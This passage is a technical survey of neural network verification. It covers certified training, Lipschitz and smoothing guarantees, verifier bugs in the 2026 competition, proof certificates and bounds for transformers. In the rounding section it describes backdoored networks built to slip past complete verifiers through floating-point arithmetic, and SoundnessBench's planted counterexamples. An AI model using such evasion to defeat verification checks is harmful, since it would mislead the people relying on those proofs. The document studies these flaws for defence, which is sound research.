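Competition tools must verify each network as given. A developer who controls the training can instead aim for a network that is easier to verify. Certified training does this by computing the training loss partly or wholly from guaranteed bounds.

The loss measures how badly a network does on a training example, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. Suppose m is 3 for a picture, an attack finds a variant within ε where m is 1, and interval bounds guarantee only that m is at least −2 for every variant within ε.

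| Basis for the loss | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | 3 | 0.05 |
| The worst variant the attack found | 1 | 0.31 |
| The guaranteed bound | −2 | 2.13 |

The true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 2.13, and computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training minimises the lower figure, while certified training, in its original form, minimises the upper one. Training can tighten this upper bound because it is a formula in the network's weights. Once the guaranteed m is above zero, the network is provably robust for that picture.

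### From interval training to mixed losses

The simplest version uses interval bounds throughout. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount that early interval training was unstable unless ε rose slowly, over hundreds of passes through the data. Early training also gradually shifted emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound loss. Better starting weights and extra regularisation later shortened the process. For a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), ε rose from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes.

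That classifier was trained with CROWN-IBP, which computes interval bounds for the hidden neurons and runs CROWN's backward pass only for the final output, avoiding the slowest part of full CROWN. In its original form, CROWN-IBP gradually shifts to pure interval bounds as ε increases.

SABR computes interval bounds over a small box inside the input set, placed around a point found by an adversarial attack. A box a tenth as wide as the input set gives much tighter bounds, but they don't cover every allowed input. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, so a complete verifier has to check this after training.

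MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), mixes the two losses directly:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_bound,

where L_attack is the loss at the point the attack found, L_bound is the loss from interval bounds over the whole set, and α is between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.) With α = 0.01, the example's loss is 0.99 × 0.31 + 0.01 × 2.13, or about 0.33. CC-IBP, a close relative, mixes the values of m instead of the losses.

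Very small values of α can be enough. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) reduced the weight on the bound loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a similar mixture. As the weight fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

### Why looser bounds can train better

On the two-ReLU network, intervals gave an upper bound of 4 and linear bounds gave 3. Networks trained on intervals have usually ended up with higher certified accuracy than those trained on linear bounds, although one would expect tighter bounds to provide a better training signal.

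One explanation, which Melis and colleagues credit to Jovanović and others, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and hard to optimise. In the two-ReLU network, for example, when the limits are exactly −2 and 2, CROWN's rule gives both lower lines a slope of 1, and the lower bound on y is −2. Subtracting a tiny constant from z1 and z2 makes u slightly smaller than |l|, so both slopes switch to 0 and the bound jumps to 0, while interval limits would barely move.

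Another explanation is that interval training, unlike training on tighter bounds, favours weights for which interval bounds are close to exact. Interval bounds are loose on this network because they do not account for the cancellation of x2. If z2 were x1 + x2, like z1, nothing would cancel and the interval bound of 4 would be exact. Favouring such weights presumably also explains part of the loss of accuracy, since a network that must avoid cancellation can represent fewer functions well.

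The paradox does not always hold. After careful tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN-IBP reached 60.9 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, while plain interval training reached 56.0 percent. The best CROWN-IBP settings at that radius kept some weight on the CROWN bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, that weight had to fall to nearly zero, and interval training's certified accuracy was about one percentage point higher.

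### What the best networks certify

For a 2026 competition benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional classifiers with MTL-IBP. Four classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and two classify TinyImageNet pictures, which are larger and come from 200 classes. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer design. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and Ladner and colleagues give the results:

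| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

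In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those queries alone amount to almost 35 days of computing.

At 2/255 the wider network was more accurate, but the verifier certified nearly six percentage points fewer of its pictures than of the narrower network's. The wider network may not be less robust, because the verifier left too many queries unsettled to tell. If every timed-out picture were robust, the figure would be 74.6 percent for the wider network and 72.6 percent for the narrower one.

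Some newer methods add distillation, in which the network being trained (the student) is also trained to match another network (the teacher). The teacher has the same design as the student and has already been through adversarial training. In CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), the student is trained to match the teacher's last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student's output on an attacked picture has to match the teacher's output on the original. The next table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

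| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, benchmark CNN-7 | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist, average of six runs | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

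The benchmark network is still ahead at 2/255, but not on TinyImageNet. At 8/255 the ReLU networks are less than one point apart, and the CC-Dist figure has an uncertainty of half a point either way, based on De Palma's repeated runs. Interval training reached 35.0 percent in 2021, and five years of work on ReLU networks has barely improved on that at this ε. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, does clearly better at 8/255 but worse elsewhere. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at large ε.

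Most of these figures are probably a little too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that others could compare results. When they instead chose settings using images held out from the training set, the results were worse in almost every case.

They also found that the long time limits added little. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds didn't change which configurations performed best, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer timeouts to verify a few more images.

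### What certification costs in accuracy

De Palma's comparison of teachers and students separates the performance lost by making a network robust from the performance lost by making that robustness provable. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks. The last column covers only the first 500 test images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
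| 2/255, adversarial training | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255, CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255, adversarial training | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255, CC-Dist | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy rises from almost nothing to 64 percent, while standard accuracy falls by about seven points. That could be a reasonable trade where a proof matters. At 8/255, standard accuracy falls by 23 points, and the resulting network misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered pictures. It also withstands AutoAttack less often than the adversarially trained network. In exchange, the developer gets a proof that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

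On harder tasks, networks classify fewer images correctly, so fewer can be certified. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached 28.6 percent standard accuracy and 14.1 percent certified accuracy, at an ε of only one brightness level.

### Building the bound into the architecture

A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs no search. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the approach, notes that certifying an input takes a single run of the network. When the sign of the output decides between two classes, the certified distance is the absolute value of the output divided by the constant. It is difficult to keep the constant small without making the network useless.

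In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change relative to the input, at 1 by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances exactly. They trained models with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The largest reached 57.0 percent standard accuracy, and 41.2 percent certified accuracy for input changes of up to 36/255 in straight-line (ℓ2) distance. A version trained for a distance of 1 reached 41.0 percent standard and 22.4 percent certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was still rising with model size.

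These are deterministic guarantees for a network about 14 times as large as VGGNet16, so parameter count alone is not the obstacle. However, each guarantee covers only a small set of inputs. Changing every value in a photograph with 150,528 values by one brightness level moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, which exceeds even the larger distance covered.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. Its guarantee doesn't require analysing the network's weights, but it applies to this averaged classifier, not to the original network.

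Suppose the leading answer appears on at least a fraction p of noisy copies, with p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The averaged classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within the ℓ2 distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The worst case is a flat boundary between two answers. If the boundary is a distance d from the input, a fraction Φ(d/σ) of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, so d equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p). No other boundary with the same p allows a shorter move to bring the fraction down to one half.

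Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. The CIFAR-10 tests in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* use σ = 0.25, with 100 samples to pick the leading answer and 10,000 more to set the lower limit on p with 99.9 percent confidence. If the lower limit is 84 percent, R is about 0.25, just enough to cover a change of one brightness level in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture. If the lower limit is below one half, the classifier abstains.

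Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the lower limit on p is 99.93 percent, so R can be at most 0.80. Ten times as many samples would raise this maximum only to about 0.95. More noise gives a larger R for the same p, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise, so p falls.

At 99.9 percent confidence, each picture has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being certified for too large a distance, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The method works with any architecture because it only has to run the network. The network must cope with noise, so it is usually trained on noisy pictures, although a denoising step can instead be added in front of an existing classifier.

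### Could a general-purpose model be trained this way?

A general-purpose language model has no label for "a harmless answer" comparable to the label an image classifier has for each training picture, so there is no obvious target to use in the bound loss.

Suitable training methods for language architectures are also at an early stage. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text, modifying the attention mechanism because the standard version has no global Lipschitz constant. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The model was probably far less sensitive than that bound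 implies, since its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. Tighter ways of computing the bound might therefore help, but they would have to reduce it by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

Interval training has had more success with Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence step by step while updating an internal state. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports certified accuracies of up to about 74 percent for contexts of any length. This result does not solve the labelling problem, because it is for a classification-style task with a known correct answer.

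Smoothing would not change a language model's weights, but it does not fit free-form text well. Gaussian noise can be added to an embedding but not to a word, and sampled replies to the same question are rarely identical, so no single reply would get half the votes. Each certified answer would also take thousands of runs of the model.

The loss of accuracy is a further deterrent, since a developer would give up performance on every task to prove one property. Certified training is better suited to a small classifier with one narrow task. Ladner and colleagues mention one such use, screening inputs before they reach a larger language system. A proof about the classifier would not cover how the larger system responds to the inputs the classifier lets through.

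## Testing the verifiers themselves

Every certified accuracy depends on the verifier being correct, and verifiers are complex programs with bugs. A user can easily check a counterexample, but mostly has to trust the verifier when it returns "proved". Researchers have tested verifiers on queries whose answers they know in advance. Some verifiers can also produce a proof of their result that a separate program checks.

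### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 wrong results in the regular track, from eight of the thirteen tools:

| Tool | Wrong results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT-ReLU |
| Act | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
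| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT-ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false verdicts of "proved" with missing or invalid counterexamples. False verdicts of "proved" are more serious than invalid counterexamples, which waste someone's time, because they could lead someone to put an unsafe network into service.

Ladner and colleagues give a cause only for Agate's wrong results. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples made them invalid. The figures fit his account. Agate had 661 wrong results on safeNLP, where other tools refuted 662 properties, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples on any benchmark. Most of Agate's 955 wrong results were therefore probably real violations that it recorded badly.

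NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. It proved 390 of the 418 true properties in safeNLP, so at least 58 of its 86 wrong results there must have been on false properties. For each of these, it either claimed a proof or submitted a bad counterexample. Without the penalties, it would have placed third.

A tool that has never been penalised may still have produced false proofs, because the organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported proving every property in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues report that the result later proved unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026 Act also reported proving every property in this benchmark, far more than any other tool.

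### Queries with known answers

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples. These networks were hard to train because giving wrong answers at the planted points conflicts with resisting attacks everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues kept the margin of each wrong answer small, since a large margin made the point easier for attacks to find. Training against each new attack tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones, so they trained on attack points from several recent rounds at once. They also included queries with no planted counterexample so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

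Every query in the 2025 competition's version had a counterexample, so any verdict of "proved" was probably due to a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 version has 60 queries, of which five tools each proved 14. α,β-CROWN refuted 45 of the others and Vibecheck refuted 39, while no other tool refuted more than 14. The best verifiers can evidently find some counterexamples that are hidden from standard attacks.

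Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT-ReLU benchmark by encoding 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, so each correct answer is known from the formula. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, each with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. The networks have only one hidden layer, so the benchmark can't reveal errors in how a verifier handles convolutions or attention. The organisers don't yet use the known answers in scoring, though they plan to explore doing so.

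Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 queries whose properties should all be true in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, such as z and 0.2 − z. In this example, at least one input is always 0.1 or more, so the larger output is too. A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately may allow both outputs to be zero and fail to prove the property.

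| Verifier | Proved | False claims of a counterexample | Errors or unsupported networks | Timeout or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 12 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 57 | 41 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 77 | 45 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false claims to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers failed when ε was 99.9 percent of the largest distance at which the network is robust.

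The more serious error appeared when the team set ε slightly above that distance, which made the property false. To prove robustness, a verifier has to check every wrong class and may report "proved" only if none can beat the correct one. In one widely used verifier, which the paper doesn't name, a preliminary step returned only the result for the last class it checked. If an earlier class could beat the correct one but the last couldn't, the verifier wrongly reported "proved". The developers have since fixed the bug.

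Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. For 22 queries about polynomial networks, the team checked robustness by searching for a violation from 50 random starting points, which gives strong evidence but not proof. Another 31 answers depend on a mixed-integer solver with its own numerical tolerances.

### Rounding

A verifier without such bugs can still be wrong about the network that a computer runs, because most proofs ignore rounding. Computers commonly run networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits.

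Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then x, then −16,777,216, where x lies between 0.9 and 1. In exact arithmetic the sum is x, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.9. In single precision, 16,777,216 + x rounds back to 16,777,216, and the final sum is 0. A later neuron that activates only when the sum is below 0.5 could switch the network to a different answer, despite the proof. The computer gets the right sum if it adds the two large numbers first, and almost exactly the right sum in either order if it uses double precision.

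*No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks with backdoors of this kind. Some depend on the order of additions and one depends on the number format. Every verifier tested handled the easiest network correctly, but all of them missed the backdoor in the hardest order-based network and in the format-based one. Where the verifiers succeeded, their bounds happened to be wide enough to include the bad output. The paper also proves that these verifiers offer no guarantee for deployed networks.

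Earlier work had shown that the risk could occur in practice. In 2020 Jia and Rinard found inputs that an ordinary trained network misclassified, even though a complete verifier had certified the network as robust around them. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor and got it past a complete verifier by exploiting the verifier's rounding.

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny, so a property that holds by a comfortable margin will probably survive them. The risk is greater when the margin is very small or the user doesn't trust the network's supplier. A verifier can account for rounding errors by widening its bounds at each step. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool, but only when it runs on a CPU.

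### Counterexamples near the threshold

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's limits by no more than a small tolerance. But a property can be true for the stated inputs and false for a slightly larger set, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

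The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated limits. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software on a CPU and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, and the result counts against any tool that reported "proved". If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't be used against other tools.

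Under this compromise, two contradictory answers can still both score. Suppose the property for the two-ReLU network were y ≤ 2.00005, which is true because y never exceeds 2. A tool that proved the property would get full points, but so would a tool that submitted the corner (1, 1) as a counterexample, because that point misses a violation by only 0.00005. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how the reference software rounds.

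### Quantized networks

Quantization introduces much larger rounding errors to reduce the memory and computation a network needs. It replaces the weights and the values passed between layers with small integers times a fixed step. With three bits and a step of 0.25, for example, the available values run from 0 to 1.75. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and anything above 1.75 becomes 1.75.

A proof about the original network carries over to the quantized one only if quantization changes the output by a small enough amount. The two-ReLU network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 by a margin of 0.5, so a proof that quantization changes y by less than 0.5 would be enough to show that the quantized network also satisfies the bound.

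*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds this change by passing one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtracting. It treats rounding and the cap on large values as a single operation, which halves the number of new noise terms. For the two smallest input sets on the collision-avoidance networks, a version with extra linear constraints gave error bounds 70 to 85 percent narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, and took 65 to 80 percent less time. On larger sets, QEBVerif's symbolic method gave tighter bounds. These networks are tiny compared with large language models, which developers also often quantize.

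### Proofs that a small program can check

Proving an entire verifier correct is usually impractical because developers optimise the code heavily for speed. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier produces a proof of each verdict, so only the program that checks the proof has to be trusted.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each proof is a tree that records how the search split the query, with a list of numbers for each closed case. The numbers are multipliers for the linear inequalities in that case. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction.

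For the two-ReLU network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the search closed three cases. Here a2 is the output of the second ReLU, and the last inequality in each row assumes a violation:

| Closed case | Inequalities and their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1); 1 × (−2·x1 ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1); 1 × (x2 ≤ 1); 1 × (−x1 − x2 ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
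| z1 < 0 | 1 × (a2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1); ½ × (x1 ≤ 1); ½ × (−x2 ≤ 1); 1 × (−a2 ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, that each sum is impossible, and that the cases cover the square. It doesn't need to search. If rounding led Marabou to close a case wrongly, the check fails on that case and the user gets a warning.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, so the check involves no rounding. It also proves that a case with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The three rows above have one, two and three variables, and they use two, three and four non-zero multipliers respectively.

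Proofs still become very large. The last row relies on the triangle for the second ReLU, which is valid only if z2 stays between −2 and 2. In a deep network, limits like these depend on earlier layers, so the proof has to justify them too. Verifiers typically record many such intermediate results during the search, including some that the final proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove the unneeded ones. The best method reduced proof size by 37 to 82 percent on average and checking time by 30 to 88 percent.

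In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues try to shorten proofs by verifying a smaller network. One part of their proof shows that the property holds for the small network, and the other shows that the small network's possible outputs include all those of the original. They use Marabou for the proofs and CORA to build the small network, and describe the method as work in progress.

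Certificates don't yet scale as far as the best verifiers. Verifying the quadrotor controller took 1.1 billion cases, so a proof of this kind for it would presumably need multipliers for hundreds of millions of closed cases. The competition doesn't require certificates for "proved" verdicts, although Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs.

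The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and formally proves that it uses Farkas' lemma correctly. This version is more reliable but slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose faster data structures that lacked formal guarantees or accept parts of a proof without checking them.

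Other researchers verify parts of the verifier itself, which avoids checking a certificate for every query. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the component of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input set, where a bug could leave some inputs unexamined. The proof uses Dafny, a language whose compiler passes the conditions to be proved to an automatic solver. The proof covers only this component, so errors elsewhere in VeRAPAk could still produce a false verdict.

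Even an exact certificate from a verified checker usually applies to the network as a function on real numbers. Such a certificate would rule out the mistakes that Troxell and colleagues found, but the neuron that adds 16,777,216 would still output 0 when run in single precision.

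## Experiments on whole transformers

Most of the methods described so far depend on the network being piecewise linear. Transformers are not, because they also contain products, exponentials and divisions. Verifiers can still bound these operations above and below with linear functions. Since 2020 researchers have done this for complete transformers of increasing size, though the sets of inputs covered have grown much less than the transformers.

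### What a transformer block computes

A language model replaces each token of a prompt with a vector, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a small feed-forward network.

The attention layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores s1 to sn into positive weights that add up to 1:

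pj = exp(sj) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sn)).

The layer's output for that token is the weighted average of all the values, using these weights. Before or after each part of the block, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation.

In a ReLU network, every multiplication involves a fixed weight and one uncertain number. An attention layer multiplies two uncertain numbers at three points: a query entry by a key entry, an exponential by the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials, and an attention weight by a value entry. Layer normalisation also divides by a number that depends on the input. Many language models use smooth activations such as GELU instead of ReLU, but this is the easiest difference to handle because a verifier can enclose a smooth curve between two lines, as CROWN does for sigmoid and tanh.

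### Bounding a product

Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. Then 1 + x and 1 + y are never negative, so (1 + x)(1 + y) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives xy ≥ −x − y − 1. The same argument with 1 − x and 1 − y gives three more planes:

- xy ≥ −x − y − 1;
- xy ≥ x + y − 1;
- xy ≤ x − y + 1;
- xy ≤ −x + y + 1.

These are the McCormick bounds, and together they describe the smallest convex set that contains every possible (x, y, xy).

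Linear bound propagation needs one lower plane and one upper plane. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for transformers, which always uses the first plane in this list as the lower plane and the third as the upper. At the corner (1, 1), the first plane gives −3, while the product is 1. This error of 4 equals the width of x's range times the width of y's, so doubling both widths quadruples it.

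Using the higher of the two lower planes at each point would reduce the largest error to 1. But the resulting surface has a crease, and carrying both planes forward for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) avoid this growth by writing the higher of two planes a and b as a + ReLU(b − a). They replace the ReLU with its lower line αz, which leaves the single plane (1 − α)a + αb. With α = 1/2, the two lower planes in the example average to the constant −1, and the largest error is 2. The verifier can tune α by gradient steps, as α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

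None of these planes depends on how x and y are related. If y always equals x, the product is x², which is never negative, but the four planes together still allow a value of −1.

### Bounding softmax and layer normalisation

Consider attention over two tokens, where the first score lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5. The range a verifier finds for the first token's weight depends on how it handles the division:

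| Method | Range of the first weight |
|---|---|
| Divide the range of exp(s1) by the range of the sum | 0.27 to 1.99 |
| Do the same for both weights, then require them to add up to 1 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| Rewrite the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) | 0.50 to 0.88, which is exact |

The first method allows an impossible weight of 1.99 because it lets exp(s1) be large in the numerator and small in the sum.

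Even with exact ranges for the individual weights, a verifier loses precision if it treats the weights as independent. If both tokens have a value of exactly 10, their weighted average is 10. But the verifier allows the two weights to add up to anything from 0.62 to 1.38, so it computes an output range of 6.2 to 13.8. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 removes this error.

Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. For example, a vector might have two entries, the first between 3 and 5 and the second between −1 and 1. After subtracting the mean, the first entry lies between 1 and 3. The standard deviation always equals this centred entry, so it also lies between 1 and 3, and the normalised entry is exactly 1. But dividing one interval by the other gives a range from 1/3 to 3.

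The normalised entries of a vector of length d add up to zero and their squares add up to d, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For d = 768 that limit is about 27.7, while a typical entry is around 1. The limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely through the layers, but it is far too loose to prove much on its own. Shi and colleagues avoided dividing by the standard deviation by training models that only subtract the mean, which barely affected accuracy.

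### Sentiment classifiers

Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers to classify reviews as positive or negative. Each layer had four attention heads and, judging by its dimensions, about half a million weights. The verifier let one word's embedding move a distance of up to ε in any direction and kept the other words fixed. For comparison, the team tried every word in the vocabulary in that position and recorded the closest one that changed the model's answer. The table gives ℓ2 distances averaged over ten sentences from each of two review collections, Yelp and SST.

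| Reviews and layers | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3 × 10^−4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2 × 10^−7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7 × 10^−10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 3 × 10^−4 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 4 × 10^−7 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 7 × 10^−10 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrinks the distance that intervals can certify by a factor of several hundred or more. Linear bounds do far better, but on Yelp the certified distance still falls from 48 percent to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest answer-changing word. The models don't seem to become more fragile, since the last column hardly changes. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly at the time.

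CROWN's backward pass would have to track how every position influences every other position, so their verifier works forwards through the attention layers, writing each bound directly in terms of the changed word, and backwards elsewhere. On smaller models this took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 seconds for a fully backward pass, and the bounds were almost identical.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, which uses zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope has to enclose a ball of embeddings in a box whose corners lie far outside the ball. DeepT's "multi-norm" zonotopes limit the noise terms jointly, so they can represent the ball itself. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), DeepT also gains precision by using the fact that softmax weights add up to 1, and speed by merging noise terms. Zonotopes are still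 used for language models, for example in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a paper on fairness certificates.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* looks for the exact smallest change that alters a model's answer. To do this, it replaces softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function that also produces weights adding up to 1. Attention still multiplies variables together, so the optimiser has to handle quadratic constraints as well as 0/1 variables, and Liu and colleagues judge the approach less scalable than relaxations. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) keeps softmax and improves its bounds. It derives curved bounds and takes tangent planes to them, which let a verifier prove robustness for many more of 500 handwritten digits on three small attention networks. It leaves tighter bounds for the products to future work.

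Liu and colleagues' 2026 method fills that gap. They tested it on classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer pretrained model. The six-layer models have roughly nine million weights in their blocks. The new planes made little difference with one layer, but with six, the largest distance the verifier could certify for one word was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method. On TinyBERT it was up to about 2.7 times. Finding that distance for a six-layer SST model took 16 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. A quicker version, which picks one of the two planes by a fixed rule, took 13 seconds and increased the distance by up to a factor of 1.8.

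These are the largest gains, not averages, and they start from a low base. Liu and colleagues measured ℓ1 distance, the sum of the changes to all of a word's numbers. By that measure, the distance certified in 2020 for the three-layer Yelp model averaged 2 percent of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. A similar gain there would still leave more than nine tenths of the gap.

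### Branch and bound without activation patterns

A complete verifier for ReLU networks can always fall back on fixing every ReLU and solving a linear program, but this no longer works in general once the network contains products and exponentials. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles general non-linear functions, instead splits the range of an intermediate number. In the product example, splitting x at zero halves the width of its range, so the largest error of a single plane drops from 4 to 2 on each half. Further splits shrink the error but never remove it, so the search can run forever on a property with no margin, as input splitting can on ReLU networks.

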